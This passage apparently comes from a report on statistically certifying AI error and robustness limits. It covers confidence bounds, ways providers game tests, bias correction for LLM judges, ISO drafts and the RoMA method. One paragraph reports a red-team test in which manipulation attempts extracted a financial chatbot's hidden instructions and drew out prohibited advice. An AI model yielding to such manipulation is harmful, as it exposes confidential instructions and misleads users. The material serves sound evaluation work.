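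Priors based on experience can matter far more. Suppose an earlier version of the system made one wrongful refusal in 1,000 cases. If the assessor starts from a uniform prior and counts those results in full, the new version has a 96 per cent probability of meeting the limit before anyone tests it. Counting the earlier results in full is reasonable if the provider changed only the on-screen font, but indefensible if it retrained the model. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors partly because reliable prior information is rarely available and others may see a subjective prior as arbitrary. In certification, the provider also gains from an optimistic prior, so the authority should choose the prior, or at least approve it before the test.

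### How tests go wrong

All these calculations assume that the cases are a random sample of the population specified in the acceptance criterion, that the results are independent and that the reference answers are right. The results can look sound even when these assumptions are false.

Test results often aren't independent because cases come in groups. Suppose the test contains 600 files, three from each of 200 households, and the system always treats a household's files alike. The provider then has only 200 independent results, and an error-free test supports a bound of 1.5 per cent instead of 0.5. The usual sign of this problem is errors that occur together, such as three refusals at the same address. The simplest solution is to draw one file per household. If that would waste expensive data, the analysis has to account for the groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions,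 only a Bayesian model that did so gave intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes.

Test files that the developer also used in training provide almost no evidence about new applicants. If 299 of the 598 files had been in the training data, the other 299 would support a limit no lower than 1 per cent. A computer can easily find exact duplicates. Leaks through related files are harder to detect, but a system that performs much better on applications from before its training ended than on later ones should raise suspicion. ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, an international specification for measuring classifiers, forbids overlap between training and test data. It also advises against putting the same person in both sets, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), which reproduces the specification unchanged.

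The surest protection is to keep the test cases away from developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began doing this in an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Wrong reference labels can make an accurate system fail the test or hide a system's errors. If six of 598 applicants labelled eligible are actually ineligible, a perfect system refuses all six and fails. The opposite labelling mistake is more dangerous because the test results give no sign of it. If caseworkers wrongly labelled 1 per cent of eligible people as ineligible and the system copied them, the test would show no wrongful refusals although the true rate was 1 per cent.

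Two independent labellers can reveal much of this problem. TS 4213 suggests measuring their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two caseworkers each grant 90 per cent of applications and agree on 97 per cent of them, kappa is 0.83, which most researchers would call strong. But they still disagree about 3 per cent of cases, six times the error limit. A third expert would have to settle those cases and check a sample of the ones on which the first two agreed.

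If a system must pass a test on every metric, and each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false pass, the risk of certifying a system that breaches any limit is 5 per cent or less. The usual correction for multiple tests, which is to demand stronger evidence in each one, is therefore unnecessary. It is needed when the provider can choose the best result, because a system that breached all five limits would still pass at least one of five independent tests 23 per cent of the time. Requiring a pass on every test instead increases the provider's risk that a good system will fail. A good system with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass them all only 59 per cent of the time. A good system that keeps failing, each time on a different metric, is a sign of this problem, which can be fixed by using a larger sample.

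A provider can easily retest a system until it passes, and an outsider would find this hard to notice. Even with a 95 per cent confidence bound, a system exactly at the limit would more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts with fresh samples. Reusing the same sample is worse, because a developer can patch the three files that the system got wrong, rerun the test and report a perfect score, even though the system is no better on other files. An assessor should therefore ask for a log of every test run, including abandoned ones, and be wary of a provider that has none. A provider that wants up to five attempts can plan for them by using 99 per cent confidence in each, which raises the number of fresh cases the system must handle without error from 598 to 919 per attempt.

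Adjusting the decision threshold on the test set is a subtler fault. If the provider lowers a single threshold to the score of the lowest-scoring eligible applicant in the sample, the test shows no wrongful refusals. The 95 per cent confidence for that one metric still holds, because the lowest of 598 random scores is a fairly reliable guide to where future low scores will fall, but the lower threshold increases wrongful grants.

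The danger grows quickly with the number of settings. Suppose the provider sets separate thresholds for 20 types of household, with 30 eligible applicants of each type in the test, and again places each threshold at the lowest score among them. The system makes no errors in the 600 test cases, but a new eligible applicant in any group has a 1 in 31 chance of scoring lower than all 30 in the sample. The expected rate of wrongful refusals is therefore 3.2 per cent, more than six times the limit. An assessor can look for groups in which the lowest-scoring eligible applicant sits exactly on the threshold, and for settings that the provider saved after the test began. TS 4213 prohibits using any information from the test set to adjust a model's settings, and recommends using a separate validation set instead.

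### Systems that generate text

Suppose a language model also writes the letter explaining each refusal, and the authority allows a serious mistake in at most 0.5 per cent of letters. The model may write a different letter each time for the same applicant, even when its "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, is zero. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) attributes this to differences in hardware and in how the computer groups requests. Citing another 2026 study, it adds that this variation can exceed the variation from the choice of test cases.

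Testing one letter for each of 598 randomly chosen applicants gives a valid test of the overall rate, because each letter randomly samples everything that could vary. Testing ten letters for each of 60 applicants gives 600 letters but much weaker evidence. If mistakes depend mainly on the applicant's circumstances, there are only 60 independent results, and an error-free test supports a bound of about 5 per cent. Repeats are still useful for finding applicants who get a sound letter on one run and a faulty one on another. The provider must also test the letters as the authority will send them. If the test takes the best of three drafts but the live system writes only one, the result does not apply to the live system.

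Public benchmarks are fixed sets of questions. NIST distinguishes accuracy on those questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. An error limit concerns the wider population, so the margin has to cover the choice of questions as well as the variation between runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and separates the sources of variation, and applies it to 22 language models and three benchmarks. Such statistical models can give narrower intervals from the same data, but an assessor would have to check their assumptions about how difficulty varies, and they cannot make a general benchmark representative of letters about housing benefit.

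Grading thousands of letters by hand is expensive, so developers often use another language model as a judge. The judge also makes mistakes. Let θ be the true share of sound letters, q₁ the share of sound letters that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of faulty letters that it fails. The share of all letters that it passes is then:

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with q₁ of 90 per cent and q₀ of 70 per cent. It makes a model look better than it is when the true accuracy is below 75 per cent, and worse when it is above. Solving the equation for θ corrects the bias:

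θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. To use it, the provider estimates q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, a sample of letters that both people and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues then calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty from both samples. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

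[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of letters in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of faulty and sound letters in the calibration set. Running the judge on more letters shrinks only the first term. In one of their examples, with about 200 calibration cases, the interval is still ten percentage points wide even with an unlimited test set. That may be precise enough to rank chatbots, but it is 20 times the error limit for the letters.

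At low error rates, nearly all letters are sound, so θ² is close to 1 and most of the uncertainty from calibration comes from the judge's false alarms. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 1 per cent of sound letters and catches 90 per cent of faulty ones. It would fail 1.45 per cent of letters from a model at the 0.5 per cent limit, and 1 per cent from a perfect model. To keep the uncertainty about false alarms alone within 0.25 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, people would have to grade about 5,400 sound letters, more than the 5,096 cases in the largest plan above, which needed no judge.

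A judge is more useful for sorting. People can read every letter it fails, plus a random sample of those it passes. If a sample of 1,197 letters contains no serious mistakes, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.25 per cent of the letters the judge passes contain one. The mistakes that people confirm among the failed letters, plus their margin of error, must then fit within the remaining 0.25 percentage points of the limit.

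The correction can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommended products that were not in a shop's catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, meaning that the judge does little better than guessing. The interval can then widen sharply.

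The same paper notes that a provider can reuse one calibration set for several models only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on each model's answers. A judge may well be more lenient toward text in its own style, so a certifier should require human grades for letters from the system under test. These graders should not see the judge's verdict before they grade. The labelling form in the study of recommendations displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls human labels toward the judge's.

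The provider and assessor can also account for the two kinds of uncertainty separately, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* does when it subtracts one allowance for sampling and another for the grader's errors. Suppose the observed rate of faulty letters is 0.1 per cent, the allowance for sampling is 0.15 percentage points and the allowance for the judge's errors is 0.3. The total of 0.55 per cent is over the limit. Because the judge's allowance is the larger of the two, grading more letters by hand would help more than generating new ones.

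### What the ISO documents require

TS 4213 requires anyone making a claim about a classifier's performance to account for the test data, including the number of samples and their distribution. It says evaluations should report any statistical significance tests or state that none were done. The tests it describes, such as McNemar's test and analysis of variance, mainly help decide whether one model is better than another. The specification contains no formula for sample size and no procedure for comparing a confidence bound with a fixed limit.

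Its controls on test quality are stronger. Besides the rules on overlap and tuning, it forbids changes to the test environment during an assessment. It also warns that cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of a data set and test on the rest, does not measure the final model's performance. The provider of the benefit system therefore cannot certify its product with the average score of ten earlier versions.

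A full international standard will replace the specification. The draft, ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), reached the registration stage on 29 May 2026, and ISO lists it as out for comment by members. Its title suggests a wider scope, but the abstract does not mention acceptance limits.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025, *Overview of testing AI systems*, covers the whole testing process. Testers first identify the risks, then choose and document tests that address them. Model testing should check that a model "performs acceptably within the intended context of use", and the specification calls it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically after release. The free preview sets no sample size or confidence level, but it ends before the clause on specialist model tests. Two companion documents may be more relevant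 to setting a pass or fail test. According to a catalogue summary from iTeh, a standards distributor, a draft of Part 3 includes statistical analysis and calibration error among its evaluation methods. Part 8 covers generative systems that answer text prompts.

For now, a provider could report two wrongful refusals in 500 cases, describe the sample, state that it performed no significance test and declare a pass based on the observed rate of 0.4 per cent. This would be consistent with TS 4213, so the authority has to write the confidence bound into its own acceptance criterion.

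## Setting and testing limits for robustness

A benefit system that meets its error limit on clean, complete applications may still exceed it on flawed ones. Applicants photograph payslips in bad light, misspell their employer's name and upload pages in the wrong order. To set a limit for robustness, the provider has to choose which perturbations (specific changes to an input) the system must withstand and decide how much performance it may lose under each.

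### Choosing the perturbations and the tolerated loss

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes it has to withstand. It compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer detector against six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies measured how well the network separated diseased from healthy images before and after the change, but a good result in one test would be almost no evidence of a good result in the other.

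The authority that uses the benefit system can find the relevant perturbations in its own files. It can also count how often each occurs, which helps to set the tolerated loss. Levy and Perl propose dividing a failure limit between conditions, each weighted by its frequency:

P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the share of cases in which condition εᵢ occurs. Applied to the limit of 0.5 per cent on wrongful refusals, with invented shares, the calculation could look like this:

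| Condition | Share of eligible applications | Highest permitted rate of wrongful refusals | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | 80% | 0.3% | 0.24% |
| Blurred photographs | 12% | 1% | 0.12% |
| Spelling mistakes | 6% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Both | 2% | 3% | 0.06% |
| All | 100% | | 0.48% |

The tolerated loss is 0.7 percentage points for either fault alone and 2.7 points for both. The total is within the limit, but an applicant with a blurred photograph and a spelling mistake could be ten times as likely as usual to be wrongly refused. The formula restricts only the total, so the authority has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

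The limits also depend on the mix of applications. If the authority launched a phone app and the share of blurred photographs doubled to 24 per cent, replacing clean documents, the total would rise to 0.56 per cent. The system would then breach the overall limit even though it met every limit in the table.

### What ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 requires

The most detailed draft on testing robustness is ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, which ISO (2025) dated 8 December 2025. It covers statistical methods for neural networks only, so it would not apply to the benefit system if the provider built it from decision trees. ISO closed voting on 28 April 2026 and has not yet published the final standard.

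The draft requires the provider to specify its robustness objectives and metrics at the inception stage, before design begins. The provider should also describe the type, variability and intensity of the expected perturbations, and it must justify its thresholds in writing. If it sets no threshold at inception, it must set one during design, taking account of a baseline measurement of the system's performance. This option is practical because a provider may not know in advance how much blur a document reader can handle, but it also lets the provider see how the system performs before deciding what to require of it. To satisfy the AI Act's requirement for "prior defined" thresholds, the provider would at least have to set the threshold before the final test.

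During validation, the provider must test each perturbation separately where possible, and then test "meaningful combinations". Six perturbations make 15 pairs, so testing each perturbation alone and every pair would take 21 conditions, even without groups of three. The provider can use the same applications in every condition, and experienced caseworkers need to decide each application only once, provided the perturbations do not change the right answer.

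The draft also recommends that the provider recheck robustness if it moves the system to hardware or software that handles numbers differently, because rounding can change an output. Once the system is in use, the provider must regularly collect representative data and apply the thresholds used in validation. Riskier systems need more frequent checks. Reusing the thresholds makes it easy to see whether the system has deteriorated, but the provider of the benefit system would also have to update the shares in the table.

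Clause 7 describes several ways to measure robustness, and two of them suit an ordinary pass or fail test. The provider can measure the drop in performance between normal and abnormal conditions, or the share of individual tests in which the system responds wrongly to a perturbation. Suppose the system refuses three of 1,000 applications from eligible people. When the provider blurs the documents, the system refuses seven more but grants one of the original three, making nine refusals. The rate of wrongful refusals rises by 0.6 percentage points, but the recommendation changes in eight cases, or 0.8 per cent.

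Counting changed recommendations is easier because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it counts a corrected mistake as a failure and an unchanged mistake as a success. A system that refused everyone would show no changed recommendations and no drop in performance, so a robustness test also needs an absolute error limit, like those in the table.

In both methods, the system passes if the measured value is below the threshold. The draft prescribes no confidence level, sample size or numerical limit. With a tolerated loss of 0.7 points, the system in this example would pass with its measured loss of 0.6. But it made seven new wrongful refusals in 1,000 cases, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rate of new errors could be as high as about 1.3 per cent. If the provider relied only on a bound on new errors, it could accept at most two in 1,000 to show, at the same confidence level,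 that the loss is no more than 0.7 points.

For rarer failures, the draft refers to methods from reliability engineering. The provider sets a critical probability in advance, and the system passes if the estimated probability of a failure is below it. Some of these methods use simulation to focus the search on inputs that nearly cause a failure, so they need fewer samples than purely random testing. According to the draft, these methods explore the inputs widely but, unlike some formal methods, offer no guarantee.

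The same clause suggests measuring the uncertainty of a model's outputs, on the grounds that a confident model is likely to be more stable. This is a weak basis for acceptance, since a system could confidently refuse every blurred application. Two other methods examine how well the data separate into classes and how complicated the model's outputs are, but the draft recommends them only for comparing models.

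A system can also achieve robustness by recognising bad inputs and passing them to a person, and the test can measure how reliably it recognises them. Suppose the benefit system detects 80 per cent of the applications whose only fault is a blurred photograph and sends them to caseworkers. If the caseworkers decided all of these correctly, the system could wrongly refuse up to 5 per cent of the undetected ones without exceeding the 0.12 per cent allotted to blurred photographs. Caseworkers also make mistakes, so the limit would have to be lower than 5 per cent.

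### Spain's guide and the case for specific standards

Spain's AESIA gives similar advice in its guide to robustness. The provider sets objectives and metrics, plans and runs experiments, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system is robust enough. The guide lets the provider choose the minimum values it guarantees, but the provider must state them. If the system can no longer meet them, the provider must make it possible to alert a human operator or shut the system down.

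If the system is not robust enough, the guide tells the provider to return to an earlier step and repeat the process until the system reaches the goal. The provider may improve the system, but may also change the metrics, the experiments or the analysis. This is sensible during development, but the provider needs to freeze the perturbations and metrics before the final test.

One of the guide's examples is a system that detects false police reports. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces a random 5 per cent of the words with others from a general Spanish vocabulary, and checks how the output changes. Random substitutions are easy to generate, but they may not resemble the mistakes people make, and they can change the meaning. If "stolen" became "sold", a different output might be correct. Someone should check a sample of the altered texts before counting every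 change in output as a failure.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general guidance of this kind leaves too much to the provider. They propose general standards that lead to more specific ones for each field, because the relevant perturbations depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The specific standards would list the likely perturbations and their causes. A public repository would list recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, and providers could suggest new methods without waiting for the next edition of a standard.

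In a report, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre instead prefers a small number of general requirements, with provisions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. General standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain, while a long list of perturbations can become outdated or encourage providers to train only for the listed ones.

Before ISO released its December draft, Tamponi and colleagues doubted that it would be specific enough. They were largely right, because the draft explains how to use a threshold but doesn't list the perturbations that a particular type of system must withstand. Their case for more specific guidance is strongest for this list, since anyone can establish from old files how often applicants send blurred documents, and there is little reason for every supplier to repeat that work. The tolerated loss is harder to standardise, even within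 one field, because it depends on what happens to the people affected. A repository open to providers would also need an independent editor, since companies have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass.

### A pass rate tied to the provider's baseline

A different approach is to give every provider the same formula. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn the AI Act's requirements into automatic checks that run before a company releases new software. For robustness, the system must pass at least this share of the tests:

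required pass rate = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The floor is a minimum for the field, and the baseline is the robustness that the provider claims in its technical documentation. Suppose three companies sell equally robust systems but fill in the formula differently:

| | Declared baseline | Tolerated drop | Floor | Required pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 99% | 2 points | 90% | 97% |
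| Company B | 94% | 2 points | 90% | 92% |
| Company C | 94% | 6 points | 90% | 90% |

The rule prevents a company from advertising 99 per cent and then releasing an update that achieves 91. The software also records each figure with its source, so an inspector can challenge it. But the provider declares both the baseline and the tolerated drop, so a provider that makes more modest claims gets an easier test. Company A has to meet the strictest requirement because it was the most candid about its product.

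Only the floor limits this effect, and no official floor exists yet. Paul and Nandy would take the floor from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one is available. The European robustness standard is still in preparation, and CEN and CENELEC have split it off from the planned prEN 18229-2 as Part 5. Until that standard is available, the provider can also choose the benchmark. The rule would work better if the authority set the floor and the tolerated drop, and an independent tester measured the baseline.

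Paul and Nandy tried their checks on a financial advice chatbot. Of 200 attempts to manipulate it, 23 per cent revealed its hidden instructions and 8 per cent produced prohibited advice. They report that the chatbot failed on both counts but give no figures for the floor, baseline or drop, so readers cannot tell by how much it missed the requirement. They acknowledge that the thresholds are currently based on expert judgement.

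Like the Chinese pass rule for chatbots, the check compares the measured pass rate directly with the required one, without a confidence bound. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its true pass rate was at least 95 per cent, a system would have to pass at least 196 of 200 randomly chosen tests. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of attack the tester sampled from.

### Estimating the failure rate with RoMA and gRoMA

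In Levy and Perl's framework, a public authority, rather than the provider, sets the failure limit and, with advice from developers, the range of perturbations. The assessor would compare an upper bound with the limit, as in an ordinary accuracy test, and repeat the test after every material update. If operating conditions moved outside the certified range, a monitor would switch the system to a safe fallback. For the benefit system, this could mean sending the file to a caseworker.

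For the estimate, they rely on an existing method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which needs no access to the inside of the model. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed it for failures too rare to count directly. It works as follows:

1. Take one input and generate random perturbations of it, typically 1,000, up to an agreed size.
2. Run each through the network and record the highest confidence score that it gives to any wrong label.
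3. Use the Anderson-Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a Box-Cox transformation, a power function that often makes skewed data more symmetrical, and check again. If the scores still fail, the method gives no result.
4. Use the mean and standard deviation of the scores to calculate how often a wrong label would exceed a chosen confidence cut-off.

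In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores for perturbed versions of a photograph had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. With a cut-off of 0.6, the method counts roughly 4 per cent of perturbations as failures. But a wrong label that scores above 0.5 outscores every other label, and under this distribution that happens about half the time. Levy and Katz use the higher cut-off because a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low, which is reasonable if the system does give that warning. If the benefit system issued those uncertain refusals without a warning, the estimate would leave out most of its mistakes. Levy and Perl make this harder to notice by using δ for both the confidence cut-off and the acceptable failure probability.

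The normality test also excludes many inputs. Levy and Katz used 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, and before the transformation the scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13 per cent of them. With the transformation, the method produced a result for 82 per cent of inputs in one experiment and 90 per cent in another. The excluded inputs may be the fragile ones. If the failure rate were 0.1 per cent for nine tenths of applications and 5 per cent for the excluded tenth, the overall rate would be 0.59 per cent, above the benefit system's limit.

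RoMA gives a result for one input at a time. A second tool, gRoMA, draws a sample of inputs from one category, runs RoMA on those that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. Separate results for each category are useful because robustness can vary widely between categories. In Levy and Katz's experiment, the average failure rate was 0.6 per cent for trucks and 2.9 per cent for cats. But the average leaves out inputs that the network misclassifies before any perturbation, so the provider has to test ordinary accuracy separately.

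gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) used it to test 100 images in each of ten categories and reported robustness scores from 99.52 to 99.91 per cent, with an error margin of 5 percentage points. Even in the best category, the upper bound on the failure rate was therefore about 5.1 per cent, ten times the benefit system's limit.

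They put the chance of exceeding that margin below 0.16 per cent in every category, but this figure also depends on an assumption about the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range of values. A robustness score can be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, but they used a narrower range of five standard deviations on either side of the mean. With the full range and 100 images, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of overstating robustness by 5 points or more is at most 61 per cent.

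### How accurate the estimates were

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the possible inputs into regions and calculates the exact share that fail. Exact Count finished within 24 hours for six small artificial networks, whose failure rates ranged from about 10 to 95 per cent. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, and its estimates were within one percentage point of the exact values.

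Errors of that size can still change the outcome of a test. One network's exact failure rate was 10.60 per cent, but RoMA's estimate was 9.64 per cent, so the network would have wrongly passed a test with a limit of 10 per cent. RoMA underestimated the failure rates of four of the six networks.

The experiment also included five networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. RoMA produced a result for each in under 16 minutes, but Exact Count did not finish, so there were no exact results to compare with RoMA's. Levy and Perl nevertheless cite the ACAS Xu networks as examples of networks small enough for an exact calculation.

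In another experiment, the researchers replaced characters in film review sentences to imitate typing errors, and two language models classified each sentence as positive or negative. The scores failed the normality test, but the estimated robustness was still close to the exact values, at 94.44 per cent against 94.61 for one model and 93.94 against 93.84 for the other. Levy and Perl accept that the method cannot support a formal certificate when normality fails. One of their solutions is to choose a related set of perturbations that produces normal scores, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The researchers had found normal scores for 82 and 75 per cent of sentences with such replacements.

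That solution changes what is tested to suit the method, but benefit applicants make typing errors whether or not the resulting scores form a bell curve, and a certificate for synonyms would not cover those errors. Levy and Perl's other solution, testing every possible perturbation, is better where it is feasible, and they used it to get the exact values for typing errors. A form with 200 letters has 5,000 variants with one wrong letter, which a computer can easily check. When there are too many variants to test, the provider can test a random sample and count the failures, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. At limits of 0.5 or 1 per cent, the sample needs hundreds or thousands of cases.

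### The claim to certify one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl also apply their framework to a limit of 10⁻⁹, the figure that aviation uses for catastrophic failures. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size for 99 per cent confidence. It does, but the answer rules out the test. To keep the margin of error within 10⁻⁹, the developer needs:

n ≥ ln(1/0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples

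At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The exact formula for a test without failures gives about 4.6 billion cases, which would take under an hour and a half at the same speed. But the cases would have to be independent examples of real driving, not billions of variations on a few hundred photographs.

In a normal distribution, one value in a billion lies more than six standard deviations above the mean, while a realistic sample of 1,000 rarely contains anything beyond four. A result of 10⁻⁹ would therefore depend on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. Even if they were, the estimated standard deviation would be at least 2.5 per cent too low in about one sample in eight. A system that appeared to be exactly at the limit would then have more than twice the permitted failure rate. RoMA reports a single estimate and makes no allowance for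 this sampling error.

The scores cannot be perfectly normally distributed, because confidence lies between 0 and 1. The network may also fail in a rare way that cannot be predicted from the other scores. Suppose one perturbation in a million covers a pedestrian with glare. A test of 100 images with 1,000 perturbations each would miss this failure about 90 per cent of the time, although its rate would be a thousand times the limit. The Anderson-Darling test cannot detect a failure that is not in the sample. Levy and Perl recognise that a narrow but catastrophic weakness could lead to false certification. Hoeffding's bound is conservative only about averaging the local estimates and cannot correct an error in the estimates themselves.

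Levy and Perl's case study is a camera system for emergency braking. They divide the limit among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, using the weighted sum given earlier. Noise is always present, so its weight is 1, but they give no figures for the other two weights and report no test images or measured failure rate. They call the case study a "structured proof-of-concept" and leave testing on a real system to future work. It therefore shows how an assessor could organise the test, but not that any braking system can pass it.

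The case study also confuses two units. Its limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation, while gRoMA estimates failures per perturbed image. A camera that processes 20 images a second processes 72,000 an hour, so a certified rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would allow one failure about every 14,000 hours, which is 72,000 times the stated limit. To convert one rate into the other, a developer would also need to know how misses cluster.

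All these estimates concern random perturbations, such as dirt on a lens or a slip of the finger, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate. If only one perturbation in a billion makes the system fail, random testing will almost never find it, but an attacker who can search for it needs to find it only once.

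## When the permitted rate is too low to test directly

The EU's indicative limit for automated vehicles, one death in 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), is far too low for an ordinary pass or fail test. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles meet the limit. That would take one vehicle driving day and night about 3,400 years, or a fleet of 1,000 nearly three and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. The provider of the benefit system needs a few thousand files at most to test its 0.5 per cent limit, but showing that an update will almost never refuse everyone would also require too many trials to test directly.

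### What testing alone can show

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. At that pace, the developers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take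 longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a perfect test record is worth. If an observer with no prior opinion sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

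t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours but only a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving another million. Anyone who concludes from such a short test that the system will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did similar calculations for cars at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used US rates for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles:

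| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

In the last row, the car has an 80 per cent chance of passing. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

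A critic on a mailing list called these assumptions simplistic. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the conclusion is right if accident-free distance is the only evidence. The calculation also assumes that the car and how people use it stay the same. A software update or a move to a snowy city breaks that assumption, so even 275 million miles might not be enough.

### Splitting the limit between components

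Engineers can test two components separately, each to a less strict standard than the whole system must meet, and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a car may miss at most one in a million pedestrians in its path. The camera and radar in the earlier example each miss 1 in 1,000, so together they would meet that limit if their misses were independent. The manufacturer would then need about 3,000 error-free encounters for each sensor instead of 3 million for the pair.

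Multiplying the two sensors' miss rates can understate how often both miss, even if nothing disables both at once. Suppose 1 in 100 pedestrians is hard to detect, such as a small child partly behind a bin. Each sensor misses 1 in 10 of these and none of the others, so each misses 1 in 1,000 overall. But both sensors miss the same pedestrian in 1 in 100 of the hard cases, or 1 in 10,000 of all pedestrians, which is 100 times the limit. A test of 3,000 encounters would have a 74 per cent chance of containing no joint miss, so the manufacturer would probably not notice the problem.

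Littlewood and Strigini say this variation in difficulty is one reason separately written programs fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nevertheless, in *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using several versions increases reliability somewhat.

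Joint failures are also too rare to measure directly. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Even at that rate, a 100-year test would have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure.

### Using earlier evidence

A manufacturer usually knows something about a vehicle's safety before road testing it, and can try to combine that knowledge with the test results. But an ordinary Bayesian test needs a complete prior distribution, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody has evidence for.

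With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure. Many complete priors fit that belief. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the assessor uses the prior that gives the least favourable result.

In a simple version, p is the limit and θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the true rate is no higher than a stricter goal, ε. After n hours without a failure, the lowest confidence that the system meets the limit is:

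θ × e^(−εn) / [θ × e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) × e^(−pn)]

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and a goal of 10⁻⁸, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes the following number of hours:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |
| 95% | none |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could reduce road testing to a feasible level if prior confidence is relatively high. The reduction comes from that prior confidence, and an assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs as much road testing as without the method.

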